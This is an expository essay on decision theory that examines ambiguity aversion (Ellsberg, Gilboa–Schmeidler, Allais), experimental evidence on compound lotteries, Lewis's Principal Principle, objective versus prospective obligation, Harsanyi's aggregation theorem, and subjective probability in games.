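Ellsberg's rule is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. He assumed that one distribution seems most plausible to the agent, and took a weighted average of an act's expected utility under that distribution and its lowest expected utility. Suppose the most plausible distribution gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and the expected utility under it has a weight of 1/4. "Black" is then worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 5/12. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives the same values if b ranges from 1/12 to 7/12.

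The rule compares acts by their lowest expected utilities, whereas an older rule by the statistician Abraham Wald compares them by their worst outcomes. Denœux lists Wald's rule among those for choosing under complete ignorance. Each of Ellsberg's four bets can pay nothing, so an agent who followed Wald's rule would be indifferent among them.

The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent satisfies all four VNM axioms when it chooses among lotteries on a fair wheel. A wheel lottery L doesn't depend on the ball drawn from the urn, so its expected utility is EU(L) under every distribution in C, and the minimum is therefore also EU(L). This means the agent ranks wheel lotteries by their expected utility, as the axioms require. It also treats the bet on red exactly like a wheel ticket with a 1/3 chance of winning.

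This agent follows the VNM rule whenever it knows the chances, but no set of credences would make all its choices fit the Bayesian rule. The two rules therefore differ in the choices they allow as well as in their inputs.

Like the earlier agent with matching chances of 0.4 for X and for not-X, this one violates independence only when it mixes acts whose chances are unknown. It values "black" and "yellow" at 0 each, but an equal mixture of them at 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow this because they require independence only when the act mixed into both of the others yields the same lottery in every state. If that act has weight 1 − a and expected utility k, every expected utility E becomes aE + (1 − a)k, so the same distribution still gives each act its lowest value and the ranking of acts stays the same.

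### Whether such an agent is irrational

Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle will say that the agent is wrong to let the yellow balls affect their preferences. If the ball is yellow, the agent's choice makes no difference in either pair. If it is not yellow, both pairs offer the same choice between winning on red and winning on black.

Raiffa gave another argument in 1961. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the agent's two choices counts. Under plan A, the agent bets on "red" if the coin lands heads and "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B, the agent bets on "black" if it lands heads and "red or yellow" if it lands tails. Someone who makes the common choices prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, and so seems bound to prefer plan A. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a 1/2 chance of $100 and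 there seems to be no reason to prefer either.

The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent is indifferent between the plans because it values both at 1/2. It must therefore deny that preferring plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands is a reason to prefer plan A. Its defender can say that each bet in plan B offsets the other's risk, because a shortage of black balls hurts one and helps the other. This protection disappears once the coin has landed. If it lands heads under plan B, the agent is left with "black" and would rather have "red". In his 1962 doctoral thesis, Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had either changed the problem or relied on a preference that was not compelling.

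Raiffa's coin also gives the agent a way to avoid ambiguity. If the agent tosses the coin to choose between betting on black and betting on yellow, its chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, the same as if it bet on red. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes this as the basis of Raiffa's doubts that ambiguity aversion is reasonable. The argument depends on the agent treating the toss and the draw as a single lottery, and the experiments on combined bets described earlier suggest that many people do not.

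One defence of the agent appeals to its evidence rather than to hedging. In 2009, Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that it can be more rational to admit that one lacks the information to choose a probability than to pretend to have it. The agent knows that there are 30 red balls, but only that the number of black balls is between 0 and 60. A Bayesian must act on a single credence in black, and the evidence does not determine which one. On this view, a rational agent needs both some justification for its beliefs and consistency in its choices, and these two requirements can conflict.

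A Bayesian may reply that the agent has no reason to think either black or yellow is more likely than the other, so the agent should give each a credence of 1/3. This is reasonable for the urn, but it is harder to apply where there is no obvious list of equal cases. Denœux gives an example with several investments and three economic scenarios. If the investor treats the scenarios as equally likely, one investment has the highest average payoff, at 41. But the investor could also split the first scenario in two according to whether there is life on Mars, which doesn't affect any of the payoffs. Treating the resulting four scenarios as equally likely lowers that investment's average to 36.25, and another becomes the best, at 42.5.

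The Bayesian can also accept that the credence is partly arbitrary and deny that this makes it irrational. Many people think that two reasonable people can have different credences on the same evidence. The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent must also make an arbitrary choice, because it has to decide how wide its set should be. Even if the evidence does not determine b, that alone is not a reason to use the lowest expected utility instead of, say, the highest. Ellsberg considered people who preferred the unknown colours just as reasonable as those who avoided them.

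The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent needs a reason for its particular credence. If consistency between choices is enough, the agent may choose some b and keep to it, and Savage's axioms give it a reason to do so. If credences also need support from evidence, an agent who refuses to choose any b may be responding correctly to what it knows.

### Allais's choices

Ellsberg's agent satisfies independence on the wheel, but many people do not. The best-known violations come from Allais. In one common version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery that gives $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The person then chooses between a 0.11 chance of $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

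Let winning nothing have utility 0, $5 million have utility 1 and $1 million have utility v. The first choice requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, which simplifies to 0.11v > 0.10. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11v. No v satisfies both, so these choices violate the VNM rule even though all the chances are known.

They also break the Bayesian rule. Suppose the chances come from a draw of one of a hundred numbered tickets:

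| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 0.11 chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 0.10 chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each pair, both options give the same result on tickets 12–100, so the person violates the sure-thing principle. No credences about the tickets can explain both choices.

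The agent whose formula uses squares, which has credences but does not average utilities, also makes these choices. If we replace tea with $5 million, coffee with $1 million and milk with $0 in its formula, the certain million is worth 0.5 and the lottery about 0.495. In the second choice, the chance of $1 million is worth about 0.006 and the chance of $5 million is worth 0.01.

| Agent | Follows the VNM rule when it knows the chances | Has a credence for every event | Follows the Bayesian rule |
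|---|---|---|---|
| Averages utilities, with credences that match known chances | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximizes the lowest expected utility over several distributions | yes | no | no |
| Makes Allais's choices using the formula with squares | no | yes | no |
| Makes both Ellsberg's and Allais's choices | no | no | no |
| Averages utilities but distrusts a stated chance | not if one judges by the stated chance | yes | yes |

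### How people choose between urns

Many experiments use a two-urn version of Ellsberg's example. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. *Quantum Structures in Human Decision-making* (Sozzo 2018) reports a questionnaire in which 200 people chose an urn for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. Of these, 158 chose the known urn both times, 26 chose the unknown urn both times, and 16 switched urns.

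If people had chosen at random, about 50 would have picked the known urn both times, so the preference for it is clear. But the questionnaire did not let people say they were indifferent. A Bayesian with a credence of 1/2 in each colour is indifferent between all the bets and can pick the known urn twice without violating any axiom. The 158 may therefore include people who would have paid nothing to avoid the unknown urn.

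In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty black or white ones to look for the point at which people become indifferent. They described ambiguity aversion as only a secondary phenomenon. How common it appears therefore depends partly on how experimenters measure it.

Halevy asked people to put a price on each bet, which separates indifference from a strict preference. His participants faced four urns, each with ten red or black balls:

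- The first contained five balls of each colour.
- The second contained an unknown mixture.
- For the third, a ticket numbered from 0 to 10, drawn at random, determined the number of red balls.
- The fourth was all red or all black, with equal chances.

The participants chose a colour for each urn and stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet. The buyer's offer was a random number. If it was higher than the stated price, the participant sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise kept it. Someone who maximizes expected utility does best by stating the bet's true value. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars per urn for 104 people and 20 dollars for another 38.

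The unknown urn had the lowest average price in both groups. With the smaller prize, people asked an average of $1.06 for the first urn, $0.88 for the second, $0.93 for the third and $0.95 for the fourth.

The third and fourth urns also test the VNM rule. A bet on either wins with a chance of 1/2, just like a bet on the first, so someone who reduces compound lotteries by multiplying the chances of the two draws should price all three bets alike. The Gilboa–Schmeidler agent does this and prices a bet on the unknown urn lower. Only one of Halevy's 142 participants priced the four bets this way.

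### Does ambiguity aversion come from misjudging compound chances?

Halevy found that people who priced the unknown urn differently from the first almost always priced the compound urns differently too. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) repeated the test with 115 students in France, using urns with two balls and a prize of 50 euros. They included three kinds of compound lottery and measured the value of each bet by offering a choice between the bet and a series of certain payments.

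| Prices | Halevy, 142 people | Abdellaoui and colleagues, 115 people |
|---|---|---|
| Compound and unknown urns both priced like the simple urn | 22 | 13 |
| Compound urns priced like the simple urn, unknown urn not | 1 | 4 |
| Unknown urn priced like the simple urn, some compound urn not | 6 | 17 |
| Neither priced like the simple urn | 113 | 81 |

In Halevy's data, 22 of the 23 people who reduced compound lotteries were also neutral towards ambiguity, pricing the unknown urn the same as the simple one. He concluded that a theory of how people respond to ambiguity must also account for their failure to reduce compound lotteries. The connection was weaker in the 2015 results, where four of the 17 people who reduced compound lotteries were averse to ambiguity, and 17 of the 30 who were neutral towards ambiguity did not reduce compound lotteries.

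All four were among the 75 engineering students, who attended an elite school and had extensive mathematical training. None of the 40 students from other fields chose this way. Four people are too few to estimate how common the pattern is among engineers, but their choices show that someone can handle known chances as the VNM rule requires and still avoid unknown ones.

Both experiments applied a strict test, so a person who gave two equally good urns slightly different prices by mistake would count as violating the rule. Halevy's results also include 17 people who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, perhaps because it was an obvious number to give. The connection remained when he excluded them.

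*Is it All Connected?* later found a particularly strong link between aversion to ambiguity and aversion to compound lotteries. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) found that most of the students and policy makers it tested reduced compound lotteries when the chances were objective and simple enough. The link with ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective.

In 2024, Wu, Fehr and colleagues, in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested whether difficulty with the arithmetic explains the link between ambiguity aversion and aversion to compound lotteries. They trained one group to reduce compound lotteries and left a control group untrained. The two aversions were strongly correlated in the control group, but the correlation was low and statistically insignificant in the trained group. Wu and colleagues concluded that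 people dislike compound lotteries mainly because they cannot reduce them, and that ambiguity aversion is unrelated to this inability. This is consistent with an earlier result by Halevy, cited by Abdellaoui and colleagues, that 20 to 30 percent of people still weren't neutral towards ambiguity after he had taught them to reduce compound lotteries.

If people avoided Ellsberg's unknown urns only because they could not multiply chances, their choices would be weak evidence for a reasonable alternative to the Bayesian rule. The training experiment makes this explanation less likely, but a preference that survives training in arithmetic could still rest on some other mistake.

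### Attitudes that vary with the source

An agent who prefers betting on one urn to betting on another may still have credences about both. Someone may be indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn, which suggests a credence of 1/2 in each, and still prefer the same bets on the known urn. In 2011, Abdellaoui, Aurélien Baillon, Placido and Wakker developed a method for such cases. They define a source of uncertainty as a group of events with a common origin, such as draws from one urn or temperatures in one city. They infer credences within each source and estimate a separate function for each source that converts these credences into willingness to bet.

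For example, an agent's function might give a weight of 0.5 to a credence of 1/2 in a colour from the known urn, but only 0.4 to the same credence in a colour from the unknown urn. Measuring the matching chance would then give 0.4 rather than the credence. The Bayesian rule requires the same credence to have the same weight whatever its source, so this agent breaks the rule when it compares bets on the two urns. The 2011 experiments applied the method to urns and to natural events, including a French stock index and temperatures in Paris.

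The difference between sources can also depend on how likely the agent is to win. In a separate study of 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared simple lotteries with compound lotteries that had the same overall chance of winning 50 euros. On average, the students valued the compound lottery at 0.36 euros less than the simple one when the chance was 1/12, 1.20 euros less when it was 1/2 and 2.23 euros less when it was 11/12. A 2011 study by Abdellaoui and co-authors found a similar pattern for ambiguous bets. A single number for how much someone dislikes ambiguity therefore leaves out how that dislike varies with the chance of winning.

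Attitudes towards different kinds of ambiguity are only loosely related. In data from more than 600 people, published in 2025, those who were more averse to unknown probabilities also tended to be more averse to not knowing when a reward would arrive (correlation 0.28).

None of these experiments can establish which choices are rational, because the Bayesian rule is a norm. Choices that people keep to after they understand the problem are more relevant evidence, which is why Ellsberg gave his colleagues time to reconsider. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) reports an experiment closer to this test. Its subjects did not fully understand the problem at first, and further explanation moved their choices towards models of ambiguity aversion, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. The paper takes this as evidence that people find such behaviour reasonable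 on reflection. A Bayesian can accept that finding and still think the subjects have overlooked an argument, such as Raiffa's, that should change their minds.

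## When chances, beliefs and other people's beliefs disagree

An agent can have a credence for every event and still not know the chances. Suppose a box holds either 70 percent or 30 percent red balls, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. The agent can either bet on drawing a red ball, with utility 1 for red and 0 otherwise, or take a sure utility of 0.6.

| Option | If 70 percent are red | If 30 percent are red | Average using the agent's credences |
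|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sure option | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

One extension of the VNM rule to this choice, the *chance rule*, uses the actual chance of drawing red, whether or not the agent knows it. Under the chance rule, the agent should bet if 70 percent of the balls are red and take the sure option if 30 percent are. Under the Bayesian rule, the agent should take the sure option in either case, because its credence in red is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The VNM theorem does not require the chance rule, because its axioms concern preferences between lotteries that the agent can recognize, and this agent doesn't know which lottery the bet is.

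The same conflict can arise with an ordinary coin. Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it before anyone can look, and the agent can bet on heads or take a sure utility of 0.6. Before the toss, the chance of heads was 0.5, so the sure option had the higher expected utility under both rules. But David Lewis held in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that "what's past is no longer chancy", so on his view the chance of heads is now either 1 or 0. If the coin landed heads, the bet now has the higher expected utility under the chance rule, although the agent has learned nothing since the toss.

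Lewis illustrates how chances change over time, using the example of a person who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon might start at 42 percent, fall to 26 percent by 11:30 after some unlucky turns and rise to 78 percent by 11:45. If they reach the centre at 11:49, the chance is 100 percent from then on.

Many gambles with familiar odds are like the covered coin. Once a dealer has shuffled the cards, their order no longer depends on chance, and a scratch ticket is a winner or a loser before anyone buys it, so the usual odds for these gambles are not present chances. Long-run frequencies, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used as their probabilities in 1944, avoid this problem because about half of all covered tosses show heads.

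### The Principal Principle

Lewis connected credence to chance with what he called the *Principal Principle*. Let C be a reasonable set of credences to have before any evidence comes in. Let X be the proposition that A has chance x at a certain time, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. The principle is

C(A given X and E) = x.

For example, an agent who is certain that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and whose evidence is all admissible, should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

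Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in an outcome only by affecting credence about the chance of that outcome. Lewis imagines a coin that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Someone who is still sure that the next toss has a 0.5 chance of heads should keep a credence of 0.5 in heads, because the record matters only as evidence of bias. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads is inadmissible, because it should bring the credence in heads close to 1 even for someone who is sure that the chance was 0.5 just before the toss. Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that facts about the past and theories about how chances depend on the past are generally admissible.

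An agent who does not know the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by its credence that this is the actual one. As the philosopher Titelbaum notes, the principle requires an agent without inadmissible evidence to have a credence equal to this average, the *expected chance*. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 0.27 that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, a credence of 0.22 that it is 0.35, and a credence of 0.51 that it is 0.8. The person's credence in heads should be

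0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

The agent with the box gets 0.5 by the same method. For the covered coin, the expected chance is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, but this calculation is circular, because a credence of 0.5 that the chance of heads is now 1 is just a credence of 0.5 that the coin landed heads. The agent's reason for the 0.5 is that the chance was 0.5 just before the toss and the agent has learned nothing about the result since.

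We can now work out when the chance rule and the Bayesian rule agree. Suppose the agent is considering several hypotheses about the chances, and choosing an option gives it no evidence about which is true. Write C(h) for its credence in hypothesis h, and EU_h(f) for the expected utility of act f if the chances are as h describes. The agent's credence in each outcome is the average of that outcome's chances under the hypotheses, so

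EU(f) = Σ C(h)EU_h(f).

If the agent knows the chances, the sum has only one term and the two rules are the same. They also give the same result if one option is best under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously and one of those hypotheses is true. The agent can then follow the chance rule without knowing the chances. In the box case, for example, if the sure option had a utility of only 0.2, the bet would be better with either mixture of balls, so the agent should bet under both rules.

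### Believing that a fair wheel is biased

Suppose an agent holds a ticket with a 0.6 chance of winning on a fair wheel. The agent has been told that the wheel is fair, but it has a credence of 0.8 that someone has tampered with the wheel and reduced the chance to 0.4. Its credence in winning should be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. If the agent can exchange the ticket for a sure utility of 0.5, it should do so under the Bayesian rule but not under the chance rule.

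This agent satisfies the Principal Principle even though its credence differs from the actual chance. Lewis warned against reading the principle as requiring people to match the actual chance whatever they think that chance is. On that reading, a person would need a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, even with excellent evidence that the coin is biased.

The agent may have no good reason to suspect the wheel, but that is a different mistake. Lewis made a similar point about a person who is unreasonably sure that a coin is fair. A principle can require credences about outcomes to fit credences about chances even when the credences about chances are unreasonable, just as a moral code can forbid all robbery and still require anyone who robs to rob only the rich.

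An agent who is certain that the wheel is fair and has no other evidence about the spin, but still has a credence of 0.44 in winning, violates the Principal Principle. Yet this agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, because they require only that its preferences fit some set of credences. The Principal Principle is therefore an additional requirement on a Bayesian agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* includes a related requirement, that a theory of probability should clarify how probabilities constrain rational belief. An agent who knows that one event is more probable than another should be more confident that the first will happen.

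*Chance as a Guide to Life* derives a version of the principle from a rule about choice. Suppose two actions can each lead only to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and the agent knows the chances. The rule, *Choice from Chance*, is to choose the action with the higher chance of the good outcome.

A Bayesian agent that follows this rule is indifferent between bets on any two sectors of a fair wheel with 100 sectors, so its credence in each is 0.01. If it knows that the chance of rain is 0.7, it must rank a bet on rain between a bet on 69 sectors and a bet on 71. As in Savage's proof, dividing the wheel into more and more sectors narrows these bounds, so the agent's credence in rain must be 0.7.

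Even known chances are a poor guide for an agent who has relevant information that they leave out. Suppose a seer who has never been wrong predicts that a fair coin will land heads tomorrow. The chance of heads is supposedly 0.5, but the agent has reason to have a credence near 1. Price (2011) discusses conflicts between rules that use credences based only on chances and rules that also use other evidence. He compares these conflicts to Newcomb problems, in which the option with the better effects is also evidence of a worse outcome. *Chance as a Guide to Life* holds that if anyone could see the future in this way, present chances would have to depend on future facts, so the chance of heads would not be 0.5.

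### Acting on chances that nobody knows

Some philosophers hold that what an agent ought to do depends on facts and chances, even those the agent doesn't know. In *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value* (1992), Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies argued that the basic notion in moral theory is what has the greatest objective value, however things seem to the agent, and that a moral agent's ideal should be to maximize this value. If an option's results depend on chance, the value of each possible result is weighted by its chance.

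Frank Jackson's drug case, published a year earlier, is a well-known challenge to this view. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Let partial relief have utility 0.9, a complete cure 1 and death 0, and suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.5 in each possibility.

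| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average using the doctor's credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

As with the covered coin, there is already a fact about which drug is the cure. Under the chance rule, the doctor ought to give whichever of B and C is the cure, and so knows that giving A would be wrong by this rule. Under the Bayesian rule, the doctor ought to give A. This case is harder for objectivists than the box, because A seems clearly the drug to give even though it is not best under either hypothesis. In the box case, the sure option is best if 30 percent of the balls are red.

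Jackson concluded that what people ought to do depends on their own probabilities, because a guide to action must be something they can use when they decide. Smith discusses a case of this type in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, as part of a dispute between two views. The "Objective View" is that people ought to do what is actually best, and the "Prospective View" is that they ought to do what is best in prospect, given their evidence.

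Oddie and Menzies used the story of Oedipus to support objectivism, and Andrić (2013) also discusses it in *The Case of the Miners*. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying, on the best evidence he had, to avoid doing either. Once he knew the truth, he judged that he had acted wrongly. Objectivists can also appeal to advice. If a colleague who knows that B is the cure tells the doctor "you ought to give B", this seems to answer the question the doctor was asking.

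But a Bayesian can also explain why the doctor wants advice, so this desire does not settle the matter. Without advice, the doctor's best option has utility 0.9. If the doctor could learn which drug is the cure and give it, the patient would get utility 1, whichever drug that is. The information would therefore raise expected utility by 0.1, according to the doctor's own credences.

An objectivist can reply to the drug case by distinguishing the right act from the sensible one for a person who doesn't know the facts. The doctor does not know which act is right, but can try to come as close to it as possible. This reply depends on how one measures closeness. A doctor who tried to maximize the probability of doing the right act would give B or C, each of which is right with probability 0.5, rather than A, which is right with probability 0.

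Suppose instead that the doctor minimizes the expected shortfall, meaning the average difference in utility between the best option and the one chosen. Drug A falls short by 0.1 for certain, while B and C each fall short by 0.5 on average, so the doctor gives A. This method always agrees with the Bayesian rule, because the utility of the best option under each hypothesis does not depend on what the doctor chooses. An objectivist who adopts it agrees with Jackson about what the doctor should do in practice and disagrees only about whether giving A is the right act.

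Some objectivists will reject that compromise. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* argues that expected utility theory is irrelevant to discovering what we ought to do in one-off or rare decisions involving risk. On this view, we cannot know what we ought to do in such cases. This avoids calling drug A right, but it doesn't tell the doctor what to do.

Andrić defends the opposite view for a case like Jackson's. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and flood water threatens both. Blocking the shaft they are in would save all ten, blocking the other would drown them all, and blocking neither would drown one. If utility is the share of miners saved, the figures are again 1, 0 and 0.9. Suppose the rescuers guess, block shaft A, and find that the miners were there. Andrić thinks the rescuers should still judge that they ought not to have blocked it, because the risk was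 too great. Oedipus, by contrast, changed his judgment when he learned the facts.

Andrić suggests that "we ought to block the shaft the miners are in" is true only in the sense that it would be best if this happened. He also argues that rescuers who saved everyone by a lucky gamble ought not to have taken it, because bystanders should blame them and people are to blame only for acts they ought not to have done. An objectivist can reject the second premise, which Andrić acknowledges is disputed, and say that a reckless act may turn out to be right and still deserve blame. Andrić leaves open why the miners and Oedipus cases should be treated differently.

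Another argument against the objective view starts from its claim that the rescuers either ought to block shaft A or ought to block shaft B. If people ought to do whatever follows from something they ought to do, then the rescuers ought to block a shaft. They could know this, but acting on it would be reckless. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) defends the objective "ought" by denying that this conclusion follows. Blocking a shaft might mean blocking the wrong one and killing everyone, so the rescuers cannot know that they objectively ought to do it.

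The chance rule also depends on what chances there are. Imagine a machine that throws two dice. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete physical description of the machine fixes the result in advance, so the chance of two ones is either 1 or 0. If we describe the machine only as throwing two fair dice, the chance comes out as 1/36. Some philosophers accept both figures as objective chances, at different levels of description.

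Suppose that pressing the button gives utility 1.5 if the machine throws two ones and 0 otherwise, while declining gives 1. If the machine is about to throw two ones, pressing has an expected utility of 1.5 under the complete description, but about 0.04 if the dice are described only as fair. A defender of the chance rule must say which description to use. The Bayesian rule uses only the agent's credence in two ones, which will normally be 1/36 for someone who knows only that the dice are fair.

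On an intermediate view, the agent uses objective probabilities, but only relative to the features it knows. For the covered coin, this probability is 0.5, because about half of all covered fair coins show heads. It is also 0.5 for the box if the agent knows that someone chose the mixture by tossing a coin. If the agent knows nothing about how the mixture came about, there may be no such probability, and the agent can use only its credence.

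### A bet that both people want

People who know a chance can all use the same figure, but their credences about everything else may still differ, which creates a problem when they have to choose together. Suppose an act gives Ann a utility of +1 if event E happens and −1 if it does not, and gives Ben the reverse. Ann's credence in E is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Ann's expected utility from the act is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and Ben's is the same because his credence that E will not happen is 0.8. Both prefer the act to doing nothing, which gives each of them 0.

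Whatever happens, though, the two utilities add up to 0. If the act also lowered each person's utility by 0.1, both would still expect 0.5 and want it, even though the total would be −0.2 for certain. They could not both want the act if they shared a single probability p for E. Even without the reduction, Ann would expect 2p − 1 and Ben 1 − 2p, and these cannot both be positive. Economists call this kind of agreement, which depends on opposite beliefs, *spurious unanimity*.

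In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem about how a group can choose when its members do share probabilities. It assumes that the members and the group all have preferences between the same lotteries, and that these preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. The group's preferences could also be those of an outside observer who judges on the members' behalf. The theorem also assumes a form of the *Pareto principle*, that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

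For example, Ann and Ben might be choosing a holiday:

| Person | Seaside | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the city and a fair coin toss between the seaside and the mountains, so the group must be too. If the group gives the seaside a utility of 3 and the mountains 1, it must give the city 2, halfway between them. The group's utility for each holiday is then Ben's utility plus three times Ann's.

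The general proof begins by listing each member's expected utility for a lottery. Two lotteries with the same list are equally good for every member and therefore for the group, so the group's value for a lottery depends only on its list. Mixing two lotteries averages their lists in the proportions of the mixture, and it averages the group's values in the same proportions because the group satisfies the VNM axioms. The group's value must then be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant, since no other function of the lists preserves all such averages. The theorem does not establish what the weights should be. They can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the other.

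### Why the theorem fails when beliefs differ

Suppose that Ann, Ben and the group all follow the Bayesian rule, and that the group must prefer any act that both Ann and Ben prefer. All three agree about the chances on a fair wheel, so Harsanyi's argument still applies to wheel lotteries, and the group's utility must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's. With equal weights, the group values the bet on E at 0 whatever its credence in E. It is therefore indifferent between the bet and doing nothing, although both Ann and Ben prefer the bet.

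Unequal weights can solve the problem for this bet but not for every bet. If Ann's utility counts double and the group has a credence of 0.8 in E, the group values the bet at 0.8 × (2 − 1) + 0.2 × (−2 + 1) = 0.6. But if Ben's stake triples, he loses 3 if E happens and wins 3 otherwise. Ann still expects 0.6 and Ben expects 1.8, but the group values the bet at 0.8 × (2 − 3) + 0.2 × (−2 + 3) = −0.6, so it rejects a bet that both members want. For any positive weights and any group credence, some pair of stakes leads to a conflict of this kind.

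The group could instead add Ann's and Ben's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own credences. This would respect every preference they share, but the group would no longer be a Bayesian maximizer of the usual kind. Ann's utility would have a weight of 0.8 if E happens and 0.2 if it does not, and Ben's would have the reverse. If the group had one prize to award, it would prefer to give it to Ann if E happens and to Ben if it does not. This violates Savage's state-independence axiom, P3, because the group ranks the same two outcomes differently in different states.

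Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that a group's beliefs must always be those of one member, a dictator, if the group meets three conditions. First, it forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. Second, it adopts any belief its members all share. Third, its choices are always Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative would be better for some members and worse for none.

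Mongin showed that, in Savage's framework, a group's preferences cannot satisfy a strong version of the Pareto principle unless its members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The exception for utilities makes sense because if Ann and Ben valued every outcome alike, they would never want to take opposite sides of a bet, and the group could use an average of their credences. Mongin also notes that his results depend on technical assumptions, and that relaxing these makes some forms of aggregation possible.

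A group that wants to remain Bayesian can restrict the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applied it only when the members agree about the relevant probabilities. They showed that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its credences are a weighted combination of the members' credences. The group no longer has to accept the bet on E just because Ann and Ben both want it.

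This seems right if the group is choosing a shared policy whose costs are certain and whose benefits exist only because the members disagree. It is less convincing if Ann and Ben want to bet with their own money. Each has considered the evidence, and a third party who stops them needs a reason beyond the fact that one of them must lose.

Harsanyi's theorem therefore covers shared lotteries but does not extend to every group of Bayesian agents. It would apply to Ann and Ben if they had the same credence for every event, even if those credences matched no known chance. When they both know an event's chance and have no inadmissible evidence, the Principal Principle requires them to have the same credence in it, but Savage's axioms allow Ann a credence of 0.8 in E and Ben a credence of 0.2.

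### Credences about an opponent

In a game, each player's result depends on what the other players do, and their choices usually have no known chances. Suppose Ann and Ben each secretly place a coin with heads or tails facing up. If the coins match, Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 1; otherwise, Ann loses 1 and Ben gains 1. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, each player chooses with a random device that gives heads and tails equal chances. Ann's expected utility is then 0 whatever Ben does, and no other method guarantees her as much.

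In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed instead that Ann should treat Ben's choice like any other uncertain event, form a credence about it and maximize expected utility. If her credence that he will choose heads is 0.7, choosing heads is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to her and choosing tails is worth −0.4, so she should choose heads. If her credence is exactly 0.5, heads, tails and the random device are all worth 0. Whatever her credence, the random device is no better for her than the better of the two simple choices.

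Some of the usual distinctions in game theory matter less on this approach. Ann makes the same kind of calculation whether she has one opponent or several, and whether or not one player's gain is another's loss. Whether the game is repeated matters more, since she can learn from Ben's earlier choices and her own may influence his later ones. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reprint the argument below von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 passage on frequencies.

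Harsanyi replied in the same journal that this approach leaves out the central problem of game theory, which is what a rational player should expect from another rational player. Suppose Ann has no special information about Ben, and he can work out how she reasons. If her credence that he will choose heads is 0.7, he can predict that she will choose heads, so he will choose tails, and her credence was too high. The same reasoning counts against any credence above or below 0.5. If each player's credence that the other will choose heads is 0.5, neither can find such a mistake. Harsanyi held that the solutions of game theory help to determine which credences are rational when players expect each other to be rational.

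The strength of this reply depends on how sure Ann can be that Ben reasons this way. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that he does and 0.5 that he instead chooses heads nine times in ten out of habit. If he reasons this way, she considers heads and tails equally likely, so her overall credence in heads is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and she does best by choosing heads. Kadane and Larkey's approach allows this, because how Ben behaves is a factual question about which Ann may be uncertain. If she were certain that he was as rational as she was and that he knew how she reasoned, Harsanyi's argument would give her a reason to have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

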